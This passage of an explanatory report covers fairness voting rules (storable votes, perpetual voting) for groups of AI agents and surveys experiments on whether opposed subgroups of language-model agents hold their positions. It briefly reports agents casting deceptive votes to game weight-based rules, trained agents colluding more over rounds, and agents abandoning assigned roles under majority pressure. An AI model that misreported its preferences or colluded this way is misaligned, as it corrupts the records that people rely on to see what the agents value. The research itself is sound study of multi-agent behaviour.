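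Suppose the four speed agents in the budget group each cast one vote every week. The cautious agents then need five votes to win a week. They receive 30 votes between them over ten weeks, enough for six wins if they coordinate their saving. But the speed agents receive 40 votes, and in Casella's model everyone can see how many votes each member has left, so the speed agents can start saving too once they notice the others doing it. The cautious agents' best chance is then a week when the speed agents would prefer to save their votes.

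The calculations are hard, but members may not need to get them exactly right. *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) found that human groups came very close to the predicted efficiency even though individuals did not follow the equilibrium strategies, but did cast more votes when they cared more. *Agenda control as a cheap talk game* (Casella, 2011) studied a simpler version that gives each member one ordinary vote per proposal and a single bonus vote for the whole series. If the three cautious agents use their bonus votes on the same proposal, they have six votes against the speed agents' four, and the speed agents need three of their own bonus votes to win.

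### Perpetual voting

Storable votes let the minority decide when to use its influence. Perpetual voting instead adjusts influence automatically based on past decisions. Lackner (2020) introduced the idea in *Perpetual Voting* with the example of five friends who have dinner together every week. Three prefer French food and two prefer Indian. A majority vote would always choose French, whereas a fair arrangement would choose Indian 40% of the time.

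He defined several rules for doing this when the options and people's preferences can change from one decision to the next. In one of them, which he calls Perpetual PAV after proportional approval voting, an agent wins a decision when the group chooses an option the agent voted for. Each agent's vote has a weight of 1/(past wins + 1), so all seven agents start with a weight of 1, which falls to 1/2 after one win and 1/3 after two. The group chooses the option whose voters have the highest total weight.

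| Vote | Total for speed | Total for caution | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 3 × 1 = 3 | Speed |
| 2 | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 3 × 1 = 3 | Caution |
| 3 | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 | Speed |
| 4 | 4 × 1/3 = 1.33 | 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 | Caution |
| 5 | 4 × 1/3 = 1.33 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 | Speed |
| 6 | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 3 × 1/3 = 1 | Tie, broken for caution |
| 7 | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 3 × 1/4 = 0.75 | Speed |

Speed wins four votes and caution wins three. If speed won the tie instead, caution would win the seventh vote and the totals would be the same.

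This rule produces fewer individual wins than majority voting, under which four agents would get their way in all seven votes, for a total of 28. Here the total is 25, because in three of the votes only three agents get their way. Someone who cares only about the total should prefer majority voting.

The rule also gives all seven agents equal influence over the whole series, though not in any single vote. This is one answer to the complaint that three agents should not beat four. Lackner measures an agent's influence on a decision it voted for as 1 divided by the number of agents that voted for that decision. The four speed agents win four votes and the three cautious agents win three, so each agent's influence adds up to 1. Under majority rule, each speed agent would have 1.75 and each cautious agent 0.

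### What the perpetual rules guarantee

The four-to-three result follows from a property that Lackner calls simple proportionality. Suppose every agent votes for exactly one option, and the options and votes stay the same. If there are as many decisions as agents, each option must win as many times as it has supporters. Lackner proves that Perpetual PAV has this property.

*Perpetual Voting* (Lackner and Maly, 2021) extends the result to series of any length. When the split is fixed, the rule divides decisions among subgroups exactly as the D'Hondt method divides parliamentary seats among parties. Each subgroup therefore wins at least its proportional share, rounded down. Over ten votes, the cautious agents' proportional share is 4.29, and they win four. A large subgroup can win more than its share rounded up, but only if there are at least three subgroups. With two, the excess would push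 the other below its guaranteed minimum.

The guarantee holds only when preferences are stable, so it suits a persistent split. Perpetual PAV lacks two other properties that Lackner examined. Unanimous decisions can affect contested ones, and the rule does not limit how many times in a row an agent can lose, a run that Lackner calls a dry spell.

A short calculation shows both failures. Suppose the seven agents first make 30 unanimous decisions about routine matters, which leaves each agent with 30 wins and a weight of 1/31. When the four speed agents and three cautious agents then disagree, each further win barely reduces a speed agent's weight, so the speed agents win 11 contested votes in a row before the cautious agents win one. More unanimous decisions would make the losing streak longer, with no upper limit. A group that usually agrees could therefore adopt this rule to protect its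 minority and find that it offers little protection in the first serious dispute.

Other rules handle this better but have other drawbacks. Perpetual Reset adds 1 to an agent's weight after each loss and returns it to 1 after a win. In a group of seven, an agent can lose at most 11 times in a row. However, the rule isn't proportional, because with the fixed split of four and three, the two subgroups take turns winning, so the smaller one wins as often as the larger one in the long run.

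Perpetual Consensus comes closer to meeting all the requirements. Every agent gains one point of weight after each decision, and the winners together lose as many points as there are agents. Each speed agent loses 7/4 points when its side wins, and each cautious agent loses 7/3. Over seven votes in the budget group, the speed agents again win four and the cautious agents three, after which every weight is back at 1. After a unanimous decision, each agent loses the one point it has just gained, as long as all the weights were above zero. Lackner reports that this is the only one of his eight rules with all three properties. It is harder to explain than a rule that only counts wins. Lackner and Maly prove that no rule based on win counts alone, or loss counts alone, can limit losing streaks.

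No rule can guarantee every individual a proportional share in all circumstances. Suppose eight agents face three yes-or-no decisions, and each agent has a different pattern of preferences, such as yes-yes-no. Whatever the group decides, one agent has the opposite pattern and loses all three times, even though the group was evenly divided on each decision. That agent's allies change from one decision to the next, so an agent can have a long losing record even when the group has no persistent subgroups.

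Because the proofs cover only some circumstances, Lackner also ran simulations. In one, 20 voters in two groups, of 6 and 14, made 20 decisions, each with five new options. Members of the same group had similar positions but did not always vote alike. Across 10,000 runs, ordinary approval voting did badly at giving voters their proportional share and at keeping influence equal. Perpetual PAV did well on proportional share but poorly on equal influence. A rule called Perpetual Quota, which gives voters more weight the further they fall short of their share, did best overall. The simulated voters were points on a plane and always reported their preferences honestly, so the results don't show how the rules would perform if voters misreported them.

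### How agents could exploit the rules

Agents have a reason to deceive under any rule that reduces their voting weight when they win. If an option is certain to win anyway, an agent can vote against it or abstain to keep its weight for a later decision, which Lackner calls the freerider effect.

Suppose the budget group uses Perpetual PAV and all seven agents want the same option in the first vote. If they vote honestly, every agent's weight falls to 1/2, and the four speed agents win the next contested vote by 2 to 1.5. If the three cautious agents pretend to oppose the first option, it still wins with four votes, but they keep their weight of 1 and win the next vote by 3 to 2. The speed agents could try the same trick, but if both subgroups do, the group may reject an option that everyone wanted.

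The temptation to vote strategically is strong under Perpetual Reset, where one win can erase an agent's large accumulated weight, and weaker under Perpetual Quota when the winning option has wide support. Lackner and Maly leave a full analysis of strategic voting to later work. Deceptive votes would also make the voting record a less reliable guide to what the agents value.

Under Perpetual PAV, whoever sets the agenda can also favour the larger subgroup by scheduling a run of unanimous votes before a contested one, as the example of 30 routine decisions shows. Lackner leaves open how rules should treat voters who join late or miss decisions. This could be a serious weakness for software agents, because an operator could replace an agent that has won many times with an identical one that has no record and therefore full weight.

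Under storable votes, an agent that abstains and wins anyway keeps its votes, so free-riding is part of the design. Each agent has to guess when others will use their votes. According to Lackner and Maly, storable votes require strategic behaviour to produce a fair result, while perpetual rules are meant to produce one without it.

### Equal wins with unequal stakes

A four-to-three split in votes won can come with a very unequal split in points. Suppose the first of the seven votes in the table is on whether to launch the product, which is worth 100 points to whichever side wins, and the other six are worth 10 points each. The speed agents win the launch vote and three small votes, for 130 points, while the cautious agents win three small votes, for 30. If the launch vote came second, the speed agents would still win four votes to three, but the cautious agents would win the launch vote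 and finish with 120 points to the speed agents' 40.

Perpetual PAV can't correct for this because it treats every decision alike. Lackner suggests that future rules could favour the agents for whom an issue is critical and give the others priority later. Such a rule would depend on information about how much each agent cares, and agents that want to win would have an incentive to call every issue critical.

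Storable votes discourage exaggeration, since an agent that casts many votes on one issue has fewer left for the rest. They work best when the two sides care about different issues. If testing standards matter a lot to the cautious agents and little to the speed agents, the cautious agents can win that vote and concede others. If the launch matters most to everyone, both sides will save votes for it, and the side with four agents will usually beat the side with three.

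### Tests with artificial agents

There appears to be no published test of storable votes or perpetual voting in groups of language-model agents. The closest work uses simpler models that learn a person's preferences and vote on that person's behalf. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) studied how absent voters affect outcomes under several perpetual voting rules. Absences led to longer losing streaks, less equal influence and fewer voters with a proportional share of wins. When a trained delegate voted for each absent person, the results typically did not differ significantly from those with full attendance.

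Shah and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which Chandak and colleagues trained a model of each country's preferences on data from the Moral Machine, a survey about moral dilemmas. Simulated perpetual votes among these models produced more representative decisions than a single global model did.

These studies suggest that software can vote on people's behalf accurately enough for a perpetual rule to work. But these delegates only reproduce someone's preferences. A language-model agent that can read the rule, remember its record and discuss tactics with its allies might discover free-riding on its own. A test could run the same seven agents through the same series of decisions under majority voting and under a perpetual rule, with and without an explanation of how the weights work. If the agents voted against their preferred options only when they had been given the explanation,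 that would be good evidence of strategic voting.

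## Whether opposed groups of language-model agents hold together

A voting rule can protect a minority only while its members keep voting differently from the majority. If the three cautious agents in the budget group start voting with the other four, majority voting and Perpetual PAV pick the same option every week, and the company loses the caution it wanted.

The weekly totals don't show whether opposed groups hold together. If a different pair of agents, one from the speed group and one from the cautious group, switched sides every Monday, the vote would always be four to three, but the subgroups would not last. Most experiments with language-model agents also follow a group for only a few rounds on one question, so they are better evidence on whether a split survives one decision than on whether it survives ten.

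### Agents that run on the same model

Divisions among agents can disappear even when the agents don't influence each other. In *Preserving Disagreement*, Sela (2026) built the AI Council, a system in which three agents each argue for one policy option. Seven other agents read the whole debate and rank the options without seeing each other's rankings. Each of these evaluators has an assigned perspective, such as security, risk tolerance or pragmatism.

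Sela ran 120 deliberations on two questions. One was how child welfare services should balance keeping families together against keeping children safe, and the other was whether a city should respond to high housing costs with rent control, looser zoning or public housing. In 25 deliberations on each question, every agent ran on the same small model, Mistral-7B. In the other 35 on each question, each evaluator ran on a different small model.

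The main measure was first-choice concentration, which is 100% when all seven evaluators prefer the same option and would be 0% if their votes were split equally among the three options. It equals the top option's votes minus 7/3, divided by 7 minus 7/3. The formula printed in the paper rounds 7/3 down to 2, but the values it lists match the unrounded version. An average concentration therefore converts directly into an average number of votes for the top option.

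| Question | One model | Seven models |
|---|---|---|
| Child welfare | 70.9%, or 5.6 votes of 7 | 46.1%, or 4.5 votes |
| Housing | 46.0%, or 4.5 votes | 22.9%, or 3.4 votes |

With seven votes and three options, the top option always gets at least three votes, so the mixed group's votes were spread almost evenly on housing. But on child welfare, one option won 32 of the 35 mixed deliberations.

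The evaluators had no contact with one another, so conformity among them can't explain their agreement. Sela suggests two other causes: agents on the same model share its leanings, and the debate they all read persuaded some of them to abandon their assigned perspective. The experiment doesn't separate these causes well, because every evaluator read a debate. When Sela rewrote the child welfare options to make them equally appealing, concentration in the mixed group was still 48.6%. Sela attributes this to the debate, but the result would be the same if most of the models shared a preference for keeping families together.

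Some of the improvement may come from a better match between model and role rather than from using several models, because Sela gave each role to a model that had used many of the words typical of that role in an earlier test. Mistral-7B was also the only model tested on its own. Running seven copies of each of the other models would show whether the mixture matters or whether Mistral-7B is unusually uniform.

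Concentration can also be lower without a split along values. Three of the evaluators had the same security perspective but ran on different models, and they behaved differently. One reliably backed established methods, while another often shifted to arguing about performance. Using several models can therefore break up a value-based subgroup as well as preserve an opposed split. The votes on housing looked more like a division by values. The performance and risk-tolerance evaluators each chose looser zoning in 74% of deliberations, and the security evaluators chose rent control in 67%. But the performance and risk-tolerance perspectives each ran on only one model, so the model could explain those votes instead of the perspective.

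Other work also finds that groups tend to reach the answer their underlying model gives when asked directly. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), the position a group's majority reaches generally matches that answer in 65% to 76% of cases, even though the agents start with different evidence and positions.

*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) re-creates a South Korean citizens' panel on whether to resume building nuclear reactors at Shin-Kori. The real panel recommended resuming, but with all six models tested, the simulated panels ended with a majority for halting construction. The results were similar when agents produced monologues in isolation, with the share in favour of resuming differing by at most 9 percentage points.

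The majority in the budget group may not keep its position. If all seven agents run on a model that leans towards caution, the four agents that favour speed may drift towards caution before anyone has argued with them.

### The pull of a visible majority

In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) measured how agents respond to the number of others holding each opinion when none of them give arguments. They simulated populations of 50 agents that all ran on the same model, with each agent holding one of two opposed opinions. At each step, one agent saw a list of the other agents' opinions and chose which opinion to support. It had no memory and did not see its own previous choice. The researchers tested 100 pairs of opinions, from gun control against gun rights to cats against dogs, on nine models.

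Two numbers described the agents' choices well for almost all models and pairs. The *majority force*, β, is how strongly an agent follows the others, and the *bias*, h, is how far it leans towards one opinion regardless of them. If m is the number of agents supporting opinion A minus the number supporting B, divided by the total, the chance that an agent chooses A is

P = ½ × (1 + tanh[β(m + h)])

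where tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. An agent is more likely to choose A when m + h is positive and B when it is negative. A larger β makes the choice more predictable.

If β is above 1 and the bias is weak enough, a population can settle on the opinion it is biased against and stay there. At a β of 2, for example, the bias has to be smaller than about 0.27. More than 60% of the opinion pairs met these conditions for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for a Gemini model and about 30% for GPT-5 mini. A strong bias can still overturn a majority. When agents chose between renewable energy and fossil fuels, Gemma's populations always returned to renewable energy, however few agents supported it at first.

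These populations could not contain persistent subgroups, because the agents were interchangeable. Even if the totals had stayed at 25 to 25, individual agents would have kept changing sides. The formula can still illustrate what might happen if agents had opposed biases, although De Marzo and colleagues did not test this. Suppose β is 2 and a cautious agent in the budget group sees how the other six voted. The table gives the agent's chance of voting for caution with a weaker and a stronger bias.

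| Other agents voting for caution | Bias of 0.5 towards caution | Bias of 1.5 towards caution |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 6 | 66% | 99% |
| 1 of 6 | 34% | 97% |
| 0 of 6 | 12% | 88% |

With the weaker bias, a single defection makes each remaining cautious agent more likely than not to defect. With the stronger bias, an agent usually keeps its position even when it is alone. The threshold is a bias of 1, because m can't exceed 1 however large the majority is.

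Two other results from the study suggest that splits may be harder to maintain in large groups of capable agents. Larger models tended to have a stronger majority force than smaller models from the same family, and bias tended to weaken as populations grew from 20 agents to 500. All the populations in the study had more than seven agents.

### Outnumbered agents in a negotiation

In an experiment by Han, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Tipping Process*, eight agents in two opposed subgroups bargained over a shared number for six rounds. One subgroup was assigned to raise the number and the other to lower it. In each round, every agent proposed a new value, gave its reasons, and scored and commented on the other proposals. The number then moved according to the proposals, with highly scored ones counting for more. An agent violated its role if its proposal didn't move the number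 in its assigned direction, so proposing no change was also a violation.

Han and colleagues tried every division from one against seven to seven against one. Violations were substantially more common in the most lopsided groups than in balanced ones such as five against three. The researchers attribute this to outnumbered agents giving in to the majority. Their violation rate counts a negotiation if any agent on either side broke its role at least once, so the rate alone does not establish this explanation. They also report rounds with more violators than the minority had members, so some agents on the larger side broke their role too.

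The feedback in the experiment may explain much of the result. After each round, an agent received a score from −1 to 1, calculated as the number's actual movement divided by the movement the agent had proposed. Suppose that every agent proposes a move of 10 in its assigned direction and all proposals count equally. With seven agents against one, the number moves 7.5 towards the majority's side and the lone agent scores −0.75. If it had joined the majority, it would have scored 1. With five against three, a minority agent scores −0.25 if it keeps its assigned direction and 0.5 if it alone switches. Switching therefore gains 1.75 points in the seven-to-one group but only 0.75 in the five-to-three group, even without any persuasion.

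The experiment is therefore better evidence about agents that receive feedback for being on the winning side than about agents that only receive the other side's arguments. Many working systems may resemble the experiment, because an agent that learns which of its proposals the group accepted gets much the same signal.

Training helped agents keep their assigned roles. The researchers trained a version of Qwen3-4B on pairs of responses, one that followed the role and one that broke it. Its violations stayed low over six rounds, while those of the original model and GPT-4.1-mini rose. The GPT models often kept their roles at first, but their violations began rising faster around the third round, so a one-round test could have made them look more reliable than they were. But training is not a permanent safeguard. In a separate game in the same paper, agents trained not to collude did so more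 and more over three rounds when collusion was easy and well rewarded.

### Changes of mind without a majority

An agent that changes its vote after seeing a majority might have changed it anyway. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. Five GPT-4o agents first answered multiple-choice exam questions separately. When the agents disagreed, the researchers had each one reconsider three times, each time from the same starting point: once alone, once after seeing the others' answers, and once after seeing both the answers and the reasoning behind them.

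This produced 5,200 cases, each consisting of one agent and one question.

| What the agent did | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer when reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Kept it alone, but adopted another agent's answer after seeing the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Kept it in both of those conditions, but adopted another agent's answer after reading the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
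| Changed in some other way | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

In 960 of the 3,277 cases (29.3%) where an agent kept its answer when alone, it changed its answer after seeing the others' answers. These changes are the closest to conformity, because the agents saw no new reasons. A simple before-and-after comparison would have suggested much more conformity, because agents changed their answers in 46.9% of cases after seeing the others' answers. In over half of those cases, they also changed their answers when alone.

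Even the 960 may include some instability, because the researchers ran each condition once and an agent that kept its answer alone might have changed it on another try. The 37.0% is also higher than it would be on ordinary questions, because all five agents were copies of GPT-4o and disagreed on questions that it already answered inconsistently. On a full set of 198 science questions, agents changed 8.8% of their answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider. The rate also depended heavily on the model. On the original questions, it was 11.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74.1% for Qwen3-Plus.

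An agent that changes its answer only after reading an explanation is not necessarily responding to good reasoning. Of the 487 changed answers, 30% went from wrong to right and 34% from right to wrong. Hao and colleagues also chose cases in which GPT-4o seemed easy to mislead and had a single peer assert a wrong answer. GPT-4o adopted that answer 64.8% of the time, and 78.2% when the peer added generic text that did nothing to solve the problem. The same text lowered DeepSeek-V4-Flash's adoption rate from 23.8% to 11.8%.

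GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on how many peers supported the right answer. When the researchers controlled what four peers said, it answered correctly 14.0% of the time with one supporter, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A cautious agent in the budget group has two allies, so losing one could affect it more than any argument from the speed agents.

Agents may be more or less stable when they disagree about values than when they answer exam questions, which have right answers. Sela asked agents to reconsider policy choices and got a quite different result. Small models reread their own reasoning, checked it against their assigned perspective, and did not change a single vote in 10 test runs. But when Sela showed them criticism from an opposing perspective, even one relevant counter-argument was enough to unsettle them.

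The same method of comparison can be used to study values, even if the rates don't apply to them. The test suggested earlier, in which a cautious agent sees the tally and votes again, also needs an identical copy of the agent that votes again without seeing the tally.

### Agents that keep their positions

*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) provides the clearest case of resistance. Pairs of models decided who was at fault in 1,000 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. Both models gave their verdicts at the same time. If they disagreed, each read the other's verdict and explanation and answered again, for up to four rounds. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 3.1% of conflicts when paired with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and in 0.6% when paired with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41% of conflicts, depending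 on the pairing.

These percentages include the conflicts on which the models agreed immediately and had nothing to revise. Counting only initial disagreements makes the contrast sharper.

| GPT-4.1's partner | Initial disagreements | GPT-4.1 changed | Partner changed | No agreement after four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 339 | 9% | 83% | 28% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 464 | 1% | 89% | 38% |

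GPT-4.1 almost always kept its position, but most disagreements ended because the other model gave way. A split lasts only if both sides keep their positions. If the four agents that prioritize speed behaved like GPT-4.1 and the three cautious ones like Gemini, the group would probably be unanimous within a few rounds.

GPT-4.1's firmness also depended on the format. When the models answered in turn, with later ones seeing earlier verdicts, GPT-4.1 and Gemini conformed strongly and Claude conformed less. GPT-4.1 may stick to its first answer, which it gives independently when the models answer in parallel but after seeing another model's verdict when it answers second. If so, having all seven budget agents vote before any of them speaks would help preserve the split.

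Some newer models also give little weight to what a single colleague argues. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* gave simulated panel members the same counter-argument but varied its stated source. They followed it most often when it was labeled as their own earlier statement and, in five of the six models, least often when it was attributed to a fellow participant. This is compatible with the results on majorities, since a long list of opposing votes may move an agent that resists a single opposing argument.

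Evidence on whether alliances last over several votes is harder to find. In *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), agents proposed laws for a difficult case, justified them and voted on them over five rounds. Some groups had ten agents, each running a different model, and others had five agents running the same model. An agent's *coalition switch rate* is the number of times it enters or leaves the winning bloc, divided by one less than the number of rounds. Its *bloc stability* is the share of rounds it spends in the winning bloc, counting from the round in which it first joins.

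| | Ten different models | Five copies of one model |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition switch rate | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Bloc stability | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Share of rounds in which an agent changes its vote | 0.72 | 0.43 |

The switch rate tracks who is in the winning bloc, not whether a fixed set of agents stays together, so a rate of 0.39 does not show that agents mostly stay with their allies. Suppose the seven budget agents never change sides under either voting rule. Under majority voting, the speed agents win every time, so nobody enters or leaves the winning bloc and the switch rate is 0. Under the seven votes of Perpetual PAV in the earlier table, the two sides alternate as winners, so every agent enters or leaves the winning bloc after every vote and the rate is 1. Bloc stability under Perpetual PAV would be 0.57 for the speed agents and 0.50 for the cautious ones, close to the values that Hota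 and Jokinen report for agents whose alliances may have been shifting constantly.

The figures for changed votes are also hard to interpret. Copies of the same model changed their votes less often, but they voted for their own proposals more often. Llama 2 did so in 87% of rounds, and repeatedly voting for oneself produces a steady voting record without any alliance. The agents had no assigned values, so they had no value split to maintain. *NomicLaw* is therefore weak evidence for persistent value-based subgroups. Counting how often each pair of agents voted together would have been more informative.

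### When a split is likely to last

The best-supported condition for a lasting split is that neither side faces a large visible majority. Experiments with bare lists of opinions, bargaining and exam questions all support this, despite using very different methods. A group split four to three is therefore more likely to stay divided than one split six to one, particularly if the agents commit to a position before they see the tally.

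Each side also needs a strong leaning of its own. Prompting an agent to favour caution may not be enough if the underlying model leans towards the other option, and training the agent for its role seems to work better than instructions alone. Running the two subgroups on different models may help, as it did in the AI Council, but models from different companies can still share a leaning. De Marzo and colleagues found that most pairs of models had positively correlated biases across the opinion pairs. Before relying on a second model for caution, a developer should question it alone about several risky proposals.

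A split is most likely to collapse when all the agents run on one model that favours one option, when they speak in turn, or when they receive feedback for siding with the winner. It can also collapse because only one side gives way, as happened with GPT-4.1 and its partners. These experiments rarely go beyond six rounds, so we still mostly have to infer how long a split would last over many separate decisions.

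### Whether agreement means that values have changed

The agents studied by De Marzo and colleagues had no memory, so even after a population settled against its bias, each agent would still have leaned toward that bias if the list of opinions had been empty. If the three cautious agents also gave way only because of the opinions they saw, they would vote for caution again at the start of the next meeting, unless they remembered agreeing to something else.

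Agents with different values can also agree without either giving way, because both sets of values may favour the same option. Sela tried to identify such cases by having Claude Sonnet 4, which did not see the votes, score how well each evaluator's reasoning reflected its assigned perspective. On child welfare, pairs of perspectives that should have conflicted agreed 42% of the time. In half of those cases, both evaluators had reasoned faithfully from their own perspectives. Sela calls the other half, where at least one had not, "suspect agreement". A low score can also mean that a small model reasoned badly, so not every suspect case involves an agent that was talked out of its values.

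Sachdeva and van Nuenen provide the best evidence that agents' stated values change along with their verdicts. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labelled each explanation with up to five values, such as personal autonomy or honest communication. The researchers measured the similarity between two explanations by dividing the number of values they shared by the number that appeared in either. This similarity rose by 30–60% in debates that began with disagreement and ended in consensus, compared with 6–17% in debates that never reached consensus.

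But the agents gave their explanations along with their verdicts. An agent that had adopted its partner's verdict for any reason would need to justify it, probably by mentioning the values that support it, so the similarity would rise even if the agent ranked its values exactly as before. The labels were also rough, since Gemini's overlapped with a human judge's by only 0.53 on the same scale from 0 to 1.

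A better test would use a new decision. In the original launch example, an agent prefers the launch only if it gives speed a weight above 0.5, and the cautious agents start at 0.3. Suppose they vote for the launch after a discussion. The researcher then asks each of them privately to choose between a plan that scores 8 for speed and 4 for caution and another that scores 5 for speed and 7 for caution. The same 0.5 threshold should apply to choosing the faster plan. An agent that chooses the more cautious plan has probably kept its values and voted for the launch for some other reason. If it chooses the faster plan, and an identical copy that missed the discussion does not, the discussion may have changed how it weighs speed against caution.

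## How opinions carry from one decision to the next

Suppose a discussion moves the three cautious agents from 80 to 60. The following Monday they may start from 60, or they may start from 80 again because their instructions still put caution first. Where they start can affect whether the split fades or returns every week. Researchers have built mathematical models of how people's opinions change, and a few recent experiments compare language-model agents with those models.

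### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

Most of these models extend a rule that DeGroot published in 1974, in which each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the opinions it hears, usually including its own. If opinions can spread through the whole group, the agents normally end up agreeing. In 1990, Friedkin and Johnsen extended the rule so that in each round an agent mixes this average with the opinion it held at the start.

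An agent's *susceptibility*, λ, is the weight it gives to the average, from 0 to 1. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) explains that an agent with a λ of 1 is fully open to influence, while an agent with a λ of 0 keeps its original opinion indefinitely. If a cautious agent starts at 80 with a λ of 0.8 and the average is 40, it moves to 48 (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 80). In the next round the average will be different, but the original 80 will still have a weight of 0.2.

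For the whole group, the rule is

x(k+1) = ΛWx(k) + (I − Λ)x(0)

Here x(k) lists the agents' opinions after k rounds, and x(0) lists their starting opinions. W is a table of influence weights. Each agent's row shows how much it relies on every agent, and the row adds up to 1. Λ contains each agent's susceptibility, and I − Λ contains its stubbornness, which is 1 minus its susceptibility.

Adding an eighth agent to the budget group gives each side four agents, which keeps the calculation short. On the scale used here, the cautious agents start at +1 and the speed agents at −1. All eight have the same λ. Each agent gives a total weight of w to its own subgroup, including itself, and 1 − w to the other.

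Because the two sides mirror each other, the speed agents are at −a whenever the cautious agents are at a. A cautious agent therefore hears an average of wa − (1 − w)a, or (2w − 1)a, and its next opinion is λ(2w − 1)a + (1 − λ). Opinions stop changing when that equals a, which gives

a = (1 − λ) / (1 − λ(2w − 1))

With λ = 0.8 and w = 0.75, the cautious agents move from 1 to 0.6, then 0.44, then 0.376, and settle at 0.2/0.6, or one third. On the budget scale, positions that start at 20 and 80 settle at 40 and 60. After that, more rounds on the same question won't bring the sides closer, because each agent's anchor balances the pull of the discussion.

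### Where the next decision starts

If the agents begin the next decision at 40 and 60, the discussion again leaves a third of the gap. After three decisions, 1/27 of the original gap remains, and the two subgroups are about 2 points apart. Researchers call this the concatenated Friedkin–Johnsen model because each discussion starts with the final opinions of the previous one (*Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, 2025).

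If the agents instead returned to 20 and 80 every Monday, they would finish at 40 and 60 every time, leaving a third of the gap after each decision. Agents that start each decision with empty memories but the same instructions should behave this way. So in this model, the split shrinks over time when agents carry their opinions forward, but persists when they forget them.

Each agent might instead start halfway between its last final opinion and its original one, perhaps because it reads both the minutes and its instructions. In that case, the gap shrinks for a few weeks and then levels off at 12 points.

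| Where agents start each decision | Gap after decision 1 | After decision 2 | After decision 3 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At their last final opinions | 20 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Halfway back to their original opinions | 20 | 13.3 | 12.2 | 12 |
| At their original opinions | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

How quickly the gap closes also depends on how much the subgroups influence each other. In the following figures, λ stays at 0.8 and each decision starts from the final opinions of the previous one.

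| Weight on own subgroup | Gap left after 1 decision | After 3 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 33% | 4% | Less than 0.01% |
| 0.95 | 71% | 36% | 3% |
| 0.99 | 93% | 79% | 46% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In this symmetrical model, a gap is permanent if the subgroups give each other no weight (w = 1), if the agents never change their positions (λ = 0), or if something keeps pulling them back to their original positions. Otherwise, the gap eventually closes. But at w = 0.99, almost half of it remains after ten weekly meetings, so a group can look permanently divided when it is only converging slowly.

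Convergence can change what a majority votes for without changing which side wins. Suppose each of the original seven agents gives equal weight to all seven, again with λ at 0.8. The first discussion moves the four speed agents from 20 to 40.6 and the three cautious agents from 80 to 52.6. The speed agents still win, but with a proposal of 40.6. If opinions carry over, the two sides are at 44.7 and 47.1 after the next meeting, and both approach the mean of 45.7. Because the same majority would win every week, a record of wins and losses would not show its proposal moving toward the mean.

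### Sequences of related issues

Carrying a number from one budget to the next is straightforward, but groups also move between different questions. *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (Tian and Wang, 2018) covers sequences of issues that either repeat or depend on one another. It uses the economic idea of path dependence, in which past decisions constrain later ones even after the original circumstances have gone. One example is the odd width of American railway track, which came from English railways and, before them, from tramways and wagons.

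In one model, each agent chooses its starting opinion on a new issue by balancing two penalties. One rises with the squared distance from its starting opinion on the previous issue, and the other with the squared distance from the new starting opinions of the agents that influence it. The agent's stubbornness sets the balance between them, so an agent that holds to its opinion during a discussion also holds to it between issues.

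These starting opinions equal the final opinions that the Friedkin–Johnsen model predicts for an unlimited discussion of the previous issue. In the example with eight agents, the next issue would start at 40 and 60 even if the previous meeting had ended after one round, when the agents had reached 32 and 68. The model therefore treats the agents as if they finished the discussion between meetings. Tian and Wang consider this an extreme form of cognitive inertia, but it is a strong assumption for software that does nothing until someone runs it again.

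Their main result covers groups with no fully stubborn agents and at least one partly stubborn agent in every closed set. A closed set is a set of agents that can all influence one another, directly or through others, and that hear from nobody outside. Such a group reaches consensus over a long enough sequence of decisions if and only if at least one partly stubborn agent's opinion can reach all the other partly stubborn agents, directly or through others. It forms lasting clusters of opinion if and only if it contains more than one closed set.

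In the budget group, even a little one-way contact therefore ends a split eventually. Suppose the speed agents give 5% of their weight to the cautious agents, which give none back. With λ at 0.8, each decision leaves 83% of the gap, and after ten decisions the speed agents have moved from 20 to about 70 while the cautious agents are still at 80. The speed agents keep moving closer to 80, so the group eventually agrees on the cautious agents' original opinion.

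The result changes if some agents never move. Suppose one speed agent stays at 20, one cautious agent stays at 80, and the other five weight all seven agents equally. Over a series of decisions, those five converge on 50. The agents still disagree, but the subgroups are gone because each side has only one member left. Opposed subgroups can last in this model only if most members on both sides have a reason to hold their positions.

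Tian and Wang also let agents adjust their opinions between issues, with each agent moving towards the final opinions of others within a set distance of its own. This step can produce consensus even when some agents are fully stubborn during discussions, because it moves them too. However, the proof assumes that the agents start with many neighbours in common. If the set distance were 30 points, agents at 20 and 80 would ignore each other during this step, so the step would not help close the split.

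The equation that links issues is a hypothesis with some support from human groups. Tian and Wang point to the cohort effect, in which people who share experiences come to hold similar beliefs. Researchers have also used a related model of chained discussions to study the negotiations that led to the 2015 Paris climate agreement. Neither case shows that an agent's stubbornness in a discussion should equal its attachment to old opinions afterwards. A language-model agent could be very easy to persuade during one meeting and still start the next with the opinion its prompt gives it.

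### When losing a vote makes agents stubborn

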